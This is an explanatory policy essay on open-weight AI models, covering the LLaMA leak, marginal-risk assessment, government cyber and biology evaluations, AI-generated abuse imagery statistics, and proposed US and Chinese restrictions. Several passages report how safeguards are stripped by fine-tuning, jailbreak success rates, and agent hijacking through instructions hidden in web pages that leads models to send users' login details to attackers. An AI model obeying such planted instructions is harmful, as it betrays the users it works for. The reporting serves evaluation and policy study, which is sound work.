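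If Anthropic sold Claude openly in China, as advocates of regulation propose, the labs would have fewer ordinary gray-market users to hide among. This might make distillation easier to spot, but a lab could still buy access through an innocent-looking customer, and Anthropic would be supplying the companies it says it wants to keep from catching up.

Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons, so the hardest case for the ban is the suspected military user in Chengdu, who got Claude's help without asking for it. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many others there are. Anthropic could make the ban's success easier to judge by regularly publishing estimates of how much of Claude's traffic comes through resellers, using the same method each time. Its counts of distillation so far cover different companies and periods, so a rising total may mean more distillation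 or only better detection.

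## Leaked and published model weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let approved researchers download its weights. About a week later somebody posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and from then on anyone could get a copy. Meta could not switch LLaMA off the way Anthropic later switched off Fable.

Meta had licensed LLaMA only for noncommercial research, but programmers around the world began building on the leaked copy. According to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, the leak gave them their first full access to a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT. Meta sent some takedown notices but did little about ordinary users, so a tolerated gray market soon formed around LLaMA.

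In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that Meta seemed not to have assessed the risk of a leak it should have expected (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead.

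The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA. They reported that it would write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they cited were people automating their Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. Their more serious examples, such as malware and financial fraud, involved ChatGPT, a closed model. They found it "easy to imagine" criminals adopting LLaMA, which was a reasonable forecast but not evidence that it had happened.

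Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On July 18, 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including businesses. Meta had tested Llama 2 much more thoroughly for safety than LLaMA, but it also published a base version without the safety training.

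Meta's later decision to release model weights openly is weak evidence that the leak was harmless. By then the leaked model had circulated for less than five months, nobody had been tracking its misuse, and fraud victims would have borne most of the damage. Meta also had a commercial motive. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

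### Why nobody can recall the weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion of them, so at two bytes each the file takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. On BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Some developers choose to publish weights this way. The French company Mistral used BitTorrent to release its Mixtral model, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on internet policy.

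A developer can remove its own copy of the weights and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't remove or repair the copies on other people's computers. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the model or add a filter the same day. With open weights, anyone can keep using the old version. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than building a model.

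Having a copy of a model's weights doesn't guarantee being able to run it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes at least 13 H100s. Most people who want to use such a model rent it from a company that runs it, and that company can cut off a customer or comply with a legal order. For this reason, NTIA expects takedown requests to work better for large, heavily used models. Many image generators, by contrast, run on a phone or a laptop.

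### How to measure marginal risk

By early 2024, people on both sides of the argument over open weights were citing studies of misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noticed that the studies often answered different questions. One would show that an open model could produce something dangerous, and a critic would reply that the same information was on Wikipedia. They proposed a method with six steps, borrowed from the way computer security experts analyze threats:

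1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters, police work and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Estimate what open models add to the existing risk after the existing defenses have done their work.
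5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast the models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published studies, one each on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, nonconsensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse imagery. Six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but that on its own it did not show that open models had made society less safe.

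They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with photo editors, but open models made it much easier for an unskilled person to target a particular person, and there were several documented incidents.

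The method is still a good way to organize an argument, but it has two weaknesses. People can read "nobody has shown a marginal risk" as "there is no marginal risk", which treats a gap in research as support for the harmlessness argument. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If people compare each new open model only with those already available, each may look harmless even when the combined effect is large. For example, if ten releases in a row each make an attack 10% cheaper than the one before, the attack ends up about 65% cheaper.

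Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines and acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also stated that their verdict on software flaws assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Neither the assumption nor the verdict has held up well.

### The advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's NTIA collected 332 public comments and in July 2024 concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government watch for risks and be ready to act. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would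 be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do.

NTIA (2024) advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it if necessary, for example by restricting access to some models. According to the agency's fact sheet, it wanted officials to choose indicators of each risk and set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy. It wanted them to track, among other things, how long a capability takes to appear in an open model after it appears in a leading closed one.

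The Open Technology Institute, a supporter of open models, praised NTIA for recognizing their benefits to public safety, competition and research, according to New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024).

NTIA measured the risk of large open models against a baseline of everything else that existed, including models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The original Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that the senators had complained about, has roughly one billion. The baseline therefore included damage done by small open models.

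NTIA also identified the main drawback of waiting for evidence, which is that it might arrive only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model. Late evidence is still useful for a closed model, but for an open one it may be useful only for deciding about the next release.

Both studies date from a period when the best open models were much weaker. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan encouraged American companies to publish weights. Proposed restrictions in Washington now mostly concern Chinese models. Governments have, however, done some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, both test open models and publish results. In their 2026 assessments of open models, the agencies still did not set a threshold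 of ability that would trigger a restriction.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Open models have caused visible harm through sexual images, contrary to the claim that nobody has seen any. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of such abuse that they judged realistic.

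The growth rate depends almost entirely on the unit counted. The next table combines that count with figures from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The approximate figures are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
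| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 26,385% |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| AI-generated still images alone | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | down about a third |

A report can contain one image or hundreds, so the rows can move very differently. Videos went from almost nothing to thousands because the technology became good enough, while the number of still images seems to have fallen. The IWF's annual report, IWF (2026), now separates these units, which helps, but a campaigner or a skeptic can still cite only the row that supports their case.

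The fall in still images did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The pace was about 80% faster than in 2024, a more typical year for still images. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) adds that the new figures exclude videos, which accounted for nearly all of the growth in 2025.

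The IWF dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of every kind in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the 491 AI reports were about 0.16% of the total. The true share is probably higher. The IWF's analysts often recognize a synthetic image only because they already know the victim it depicts, so they must be counting some AI images as photographs, and they will miss more as generators improve. On the other hand, if analysts look harder for AI material, they will find more of it even if the amount stays the same.

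Children's own complaints don't depend on how hard analysts search. InternetUA reports that a British service that helps children get images of themselves removed had received 420 complaints in 2026 about images the children believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These numbers are small, and publicity about the service may have raised them.

The IWF's figures do not show which models made the images. Open models probably made many of them, because people can run them privately, adapt them and remove their safeguards, while the developer of a closed image generator can refuse requests and ban accounts. But closed models fail too, and the senators' letter cited a case involving ChatGPT. Any exact figure for the share made with open models would be a guess.

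Withdrawing the general image models is not practical because so many people have copies. Kapoor and colleagues thought the authorities could still act against models adapted specifically for abuse and against the websites that distribute them. Britain has taken roughly this approach by banning the adaptation and distribution of models for abuse. Such a ban doesn't require anyone to decide whether open weights are good or bad in general.

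### Cyberattacks

AISI has tested the hacking ability of leading AI models since 2023, and the best have always been closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. AISI gives both kinds of model the same tests, finds the closed model that performed about as well as a given open one, and counts the months between their release dates.

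It tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated computer networks that a model had to break through step by step on its own. The short tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience. The closed models in the table are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
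|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, about equal | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5, about equal | nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5, about equal | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Main simulated network | Sonnet 4.5, somewhat better | more than 7 months |

AISI summarized this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row doesn't fit that summary, so the range describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, more than open models in general. Other official figures are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the general lag at four to eight months based on outside data. In June 2026 an AISI official said it was five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier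 models* (Figueiredo, 2026). The gap has probably narrowed, but the ranges overlap and rest on a few models.

The lag also doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less, so someone attacking thousands of companies at once might prefer the weaker model.

Closed models jumped ahead again in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match them. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested the next open contender, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July, before Moonshot published the weights. In the main simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In a separate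 test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries seven times has about an even chance of succeeding. But the simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no one defending it, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of the attempts. Moonshot released the weights soon afterward, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

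These tests measure what a model can do. For evidence of what attackers were doing with such models, the best source in late 2026 was Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on security and hears from them about attacks. The British picture changed quickly that autumn:

- On September 22, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.
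- On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the months to come, while experts still had not seen more exploitation of the flaws, as reported in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
- On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

So the rise had apparently been under way for weeks while people were still saying it had not appeared. The statements are not quite comparable, because the earlier ones concern attacks in general and the last concerns attacks that used AI. Even so, anyone who made the harmlessness argument on November 3 would have been relying on a delay in reporting.

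The NCSC reports in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attackers were using automated hacking programs, many of them written to help companies test their own security, with either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had seen both criminals and state-backed groups using it.

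Skeptics can also cite the NCSC, which reported that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, that the programs gave a typical attacker no new abilities, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Under the method of Kapoor and colleagues, the marginal risk is that the programs make attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. Attackers who can exploit only known weaknesses are still more dangerous when they can quickly try many more systems. An earlier NCSC assessment had similarly forecast more attacks by 2027 on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

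The NCSC did not publish a count of the attacks or say how many involved open models and how many involved resold access to closed ones. If most attackers use resold access, restricting open weights would do little for now, and the same is true of shutting down every reseller if most use open models. Attackers can also switch between the two, so closing off one supply might only move them to the other.

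According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on December 1 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by about mid-2027.

### Biology

The harmlessness argument looks strongest for biological weapons, because no publicly known attack has been traced to an AI model, open or closed. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two experiments from early 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, which found that language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information for a biological attack. In OpenAI's study, people with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher on the planning tasks than people with the internet alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

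Those studies tested models that are now far out of date. By December 2025 AISI had found that AI models outperformed biologists and chemists with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting failed experiments. Troubleshooting matters most because a library book can't give that help. AISI did not say that open models had reached this level, and it warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. But if the general lag of four to eight months is roughly right for biology, open models would have reached it by about August 2026.

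The lack of incidents is weak evidence about the rate of a rare event. If attacks happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. About 3.75 years passed between the LLaMA leak and December 2026, so a record with no attacks can rule out only rates above roughly 0.8 per year. If only the models since late 2025 were good enough to matter, it rules out only rates above about three per year. The true rate is surely far lower than either, but the reason to believe this is that biological attacks were very rare before AI, not that none have happened since the leak. Even an alarming rate of one attack every 50 years would almost always produce the same record.

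Better questions are how much the models help and what else stands in an attacker's way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that information may not be the main obstacle and that controls on later steps might work better. NTIA likewise mentioned restricting access to materials as one response to biological risk. Someone with a perfect recipe still needs equipment, ingredients and practice, though a model that is good at troubleshooting reduces the practice needed. Checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA would work whether the buyer had used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

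### Who sees the misuse

Developers of closed models can monitor use on their own servers. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger number because it knew enough about each to classify the attackers' techniques. Developers of open models cannot compile such a list for copies that people run on their own machines. If someone uses a downloaded model to write a fraudulent letter, the only record may be on that person's laptop.

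Some use of open models can still be tracked. A company that runs an open model for customers knows which model they are using and could keep records, so developers could work with these companies to catch misuse. Much of the use of the largest open models probably goes through such companies, because those models need expensive hardware. Records are worst for image generators, which are often small enough to run at home.

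The imbalance can make either kind of model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model and 1,000 others try to misuse an open one. The closed model's developer catches and publishes 300 cases, while police and victims trace 20 of the open model's cases. Someone who compares published cases will conclude that the closed model is 15 times as dangerous, although the same number of people tried to misuse each and the closed model's record looks worse only because its developer caught more of them.

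Suppose someone counts only completed attacks that investigators trace to a model. The developer's bans stopped 300 people, so 700 attacks went ahead with the closed model, compared with 1,000 with the open one. Investigators trace 1% of the 700, or 7, because a closed model leaves little on the attacker's computer and a reseller may hide the account. They still trace 2% of the open model's 1,000 attacks, or 20, because the weights are on the computers they seize. The open model therefore looks nearly three times as dangerous as the closed one, though it was used in only about 1.4 times as many attacks.

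Two other things make open models look worse than they are. If Anthropic bans a hacker who then downloads GLM-5.2, the open model has one more misuser, but the total number of misusers stays the same. And an investigator who can't identify the model behind an attack may assume it was open because a closed developer would have noticed, which is a poor assumption when access to closed models is resold.

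Laboratory comparisons of open and closed models have their own biases. To measure full ability, CAISI turned off the outer safeguards of American closed models before testing them against Kimi K3, so the closed models in its charts can do more harm than the versions the public can buy. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them and a determined user might.

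Counting harm where it occurs gets around the imbalance. Hospitals counted EVALI patients wherever their cartridges came from, and the IWF counts images whichever model made them. Organizations under attack told the NCSC what had happened, so it could report on attackers' use of open models, which no developer could see. Such counts miss harm that victims don't notice, and they rarely identify the model, but they don't depend on the developer's willingness to look.

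### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that the harm is small and that closed models have drawbacks of their own that people tend to leave out of the comparison.

Research is their least disputed example. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and many safety researchers need them too, including AISI's own Model Transparency team. Researchers also need a model that stays the same, but developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Some studies need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how rude people are to each other online. The study of resellers showed that a researcher who pays for a closed model may not even get that model, a problem that downloading the weights avoids. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights alone are not enough for some research.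 To trace a bias to its source, scientists need the training data, which most developers of open models don't release.

Open models also cost much less. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about $6 million at 2024 rental prices. After Meta paid for that training, small companies and universities could adapt the models for a tiny fraction of the amount. These adaptations have helped people who speak languages that large companies neglect. But low prices, such as the 28 cents that a task cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro, attract criminals as well as students.

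The argument that open weights make users less dependent on a few companies has become stronger since the Fable shutdown, because a business that had built its product on a downloaded model would not have been affected. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' or customers' records to anyone. Open weights also let more people decide what a model should be willing to discuss, instead of leaving that to a handful of developers. This independence is limited because few organizations can afford to train a leading open model, and any of them could stop publishing. Existing copies would remain but would gradually fall behind newer models. Open models also don't reduce dependence on the few companies that make the chips.

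The most contested argument concerns defense. Defenders can use an open model to search their own code for flaws without showing the code to an outside company. In early research, language models helped a widely used testing tool examine more of a program's code, and Google has used them to explain what a suspicious file does. Kapoor and colleagues expected cheap AI to favor defense because defenders can inspect and repair their own systems, which outsiders normally can't. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers would gain more, at least for now, because defenders can't yet trust AI to act on their systems unsupervised. A mistake could cause an outage, which would hurt the defender but not the attacker.

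Chismon seems right about the short term. But ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, so a shortage of AI tools was not the victims' main problem. An open model that checks a small company's systems for missing updates might help a lot, if somebody at the company runs it.

Supporters of open weights can also argue that the reporting imbalance hides benefits. A clinic that uses an open model to summarize records on its own computer leaves no more trace than a fraudster does. Closed developers can publish figures on useful work as well as on misuse, while the private benefits of open weights go uncounted. Anyone who assumes a lot of hidden misuse should also assume a lot of hidden benefit, probably more than the misuse, since most people who download a model are not criminals. But the benefits are mostly many small savings, and one successful biological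 attack could outweigh all of them.

The best reason for caution is that a developer can't take back published weights, but can publish a closed model's weights later. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for people with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become freely available. A developer of open models could create some of this time by selling access through its own servers first and watching for misuse. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3, but planned to publish the weights only 11 days after launch. AISI and CAISI managed a preliminary assessment in that time, but criminals would hardly have had time to try the model. With a delay of several months, Moonshot would have lost customers who wanted to run the model themselves.

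## Limits on Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot could choose when to publish Kimi K3, and no government outside China could overrule it. Foreign regulators first faced this problem in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it said matched OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to train. Within days, the DeepSeek app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store.

### What the DeepSeek bans reached

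On January 28, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it kept the data in China. The company replied the next day that European law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The authority found that the website still worked in Italy, and on January 30 it barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later and lists governments that kept DeepSeek off official devices, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the United States, the Pentagon, NASA, Congress and several states did the same. *DeepSeek and the China data question* (Christakis) reports investigations in 13 European jurisdictions.

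DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release, but that figure is worldwide and most of the world had no ban, so it doesn't show that the bans failed. Microsoft researchers put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American AI companies don't sell to China, and the other three are under Western sanctions, so DeepSeek had little American competition in any of them. Its share stayed low in the West.

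Christakis and Raj credit Western regulators with keeping use of DeepSeek's chatbot low in the West. They may be right, but Westerners also already had ChatGPT and so had less reason to switch. Comparing use in Italy, which banned the chatbot, with use in European countries that only investigated it would be a better test of the ban's effect.

South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek than Italy did. Its regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including orders to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek suspended its Korean service, let users keep their data out of training, stopped passing data to another Chinese company, and resumed service within ten weeks. The case modestly supports the argument for regulation, though the outcome depended on DeepSeek wanting Korean customers enough to comply.

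All these measures dealt with the chatbot, which sends whatever users type to servers in China. Users' data was at risk. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys. But DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a license that lets anyone use them. An Italian company that runs R1 on its own computers sends nothing to China, so Italy's ban doesn't affect it.

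The figures that people cite for the popularity of Chinese AI mix the two products.

| Usage figure | What it counts | Could a ban on the app lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| 960% rise in downloads | Probably the app | Yes, where there is a ban |
| 89% of the market in China, 43% in Russia | The DeepSeek service | Yes, where there is a ban |
| About 61% of traffic among OpenRouter's top models | Developers' requests to Chinese open models | No |
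| 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | Models that people built on Chinese weights | No |

The 960% figure probably refers to the app, since Christakis cites it alongside the service's market shares, but he doesn't specify. The 63% figure from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is based on the number of models rather than users, so a student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with a million users.

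### Risks that stay in the weights

Running DeepSeek at home removes the risk that China will collect the data, but the models are still easier to jailbreak than American ones. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so its results reflect the weights rather than the company's servers. Using 17 well-known jailbreaks, the testers got DeepSeek's models to comply with 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

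That gap matters less than it seems for deliberate misuse. Someone who has an open model's weights can quickly strip out its safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak, as research cited by Lawfare showed in May 2026. The gap matters more to a business that offers the model to the public and expects it to refuse harmful requests.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The most robust DeepSeek model tried to send the user's login details to the attacker in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The victim in this case is an honest user, who may have chosen to run the model privately for security.

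Modified copies are a separate hazard. The security company Protect AI found nothing wrong with R1's official weights but found altered versions on Hugging Face that could run arbitrary code when loaded. As with vaping cartridges in 2019, part of the danger came from unofficial suppliers rather than the original product. Users can avoid that part by downloading the official weights.

### The American debate after Kimi K3

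Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Within a day of the announcement, the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for web design code, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Fedasiuk wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

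Most of the options that Washington discussed were old. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes a July 20 report by Axios, lists them:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a license.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could warn businesses about the risks of Chinese models.
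- The president could order American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability if something went wrong.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers over supply-chain security.

Officials had considered these ideas earlier but dropped them because colleagues feared they would hurt innovation. By July several of those colleagues had left, and the remaining officials preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually. A source told Axios this approach was meant to be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

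The Entity List would limit Chinese open-weight models indirectly. It restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a file sends the company almost nothing. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, and cautious American businesses might stop using its models, but the weights would still be available to download.

Opponents organized quickly. In a July 24 letter published by Microsoft (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations argued that open weights make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available" and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. Some signatories would also lose money from a ban, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused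 the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models every few months.

*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, from Brookings, compares a ban with the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. The comparison works for the commercial side of the argument but not for misuse, because people don't worry that cheap electric cars will help their owners commit crimes.

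*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over copying American models, and that Americans could still use Chinese open models commercially. Congress was working on limits to the government's own use of these models. In December 2025 it had told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the next defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Both bills were still proposals when Zhou wrote.

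Anthropic reported that new defenses had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defenses might make government action less urgent. The defenses could slow the next Chinese model if copying matters as much as Anthropic believes, but they would not affect models already published.

### Where a control could still work

Khawam argues that controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American export law is flexible enough for the government to try several. Cremean (2026) describes how the Export Control Reform Act expanded "catch-all" rules, which apply to particular users and uses as well as particular products.

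The November rule on foreign data centers targets one such chokepoint, the computing power needed to train the next model. If the rule works, it will affect future models but not Kimi K3.

One way to limit Chinese open-weight models is through the companies that host them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would take 35 H100 chips just to hold the model in memory. At $25,000 each, those chips cost about $875,000. Few people can afford that, so most American users will rent the model from a hosting company, and a liability order would give hosting companies a reason to drop it. Moonshot, the model's developer, already restricts hosting through its license, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. But Americans could still rent Kimi K3 from a company in another country, and the order wouldn't affect smaller models that run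 on one machine.

Government purchasing is the easiest place to restrict these models, because the government decides what it buys. Restricting them is harder when the rule also covers derived models. The Senate bill covers any model substantially derived from a banned one, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or training on its answers. A software company could sincerely promise that its product contained no Chinese model and be wrong. The fingerprinting test that exposed dishonest resellers wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, even though it was identifying unmodified models, which should be easier than tracing the origins of altered ones.

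A ban that applies to everyone is much harder. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Two months earlier, in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) wrote that a ban on downloading may not be lawful, which is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

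The main legal doubt about these limits is whether they violate free speech protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The encryption cases of the 1990s don't settle the question because they concerned source code, which programmers read and discuss, while nobody can learn what a developer was trying to express by reading a model's weights.

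Whether a ban on Chinese open-weight models would be futile depends on which harm it is supposed to prevent. It would do little about hacking or fraud, because criminals would ignore it and download the models from foreign websites. But law-abiding companies such as banks and hospitals would obey it, so it would largely prevent American companies from coming to depend on Chinese technology, even if no one else complied.

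### Why published weights are exempt

The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 was the first US attempt at a general control on model weights. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except to companies based in 18 allied countries. It exempted every model whose weights were already public, and any closed model weaker than the most powerful public one. The Trump administration soon abandoned the framework. McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the administration was still not enforcing the framework's controls on models when it imposed new ones on Fable.

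China's draft of October 16, 2026, has a similar exemption. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, but not technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or an app. The American order on Fable, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's own servers.

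The argument for the exemption is mostly practical. A license requirement can't remove copies that people already have, so it would burden only the companies that apply for licenses. Controlling a closed model that is weaker than a free one is also pointless, since a refused buyer can download something better and only the seller loses. This is close to the reasoning behind the foreign availability test, except that the exemption applies automatically, without requiring proof. *Blanket Bans on Software Exports Are Not the Solution to the AI Arms Race*, in Just Security, adds that partial limits on public information would leak and disrupt innovation. It also attributes the 2025 exemption partly to open-source developers' strong political opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

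The problem is that whoever publishes the strongest model sets the limit for everyone. GLM-5.2 was about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tests. If regulators had kept the 2025 exemption but ranked models by those tests, every closed model weaker than Opus 4.6 would have come off the American control list when a Chinese company published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, without any American official deciding that those models were safe to export. The limit could only rise. With open models four to seven months behind, a control on any closed model's weights would typically last about four to seven months.

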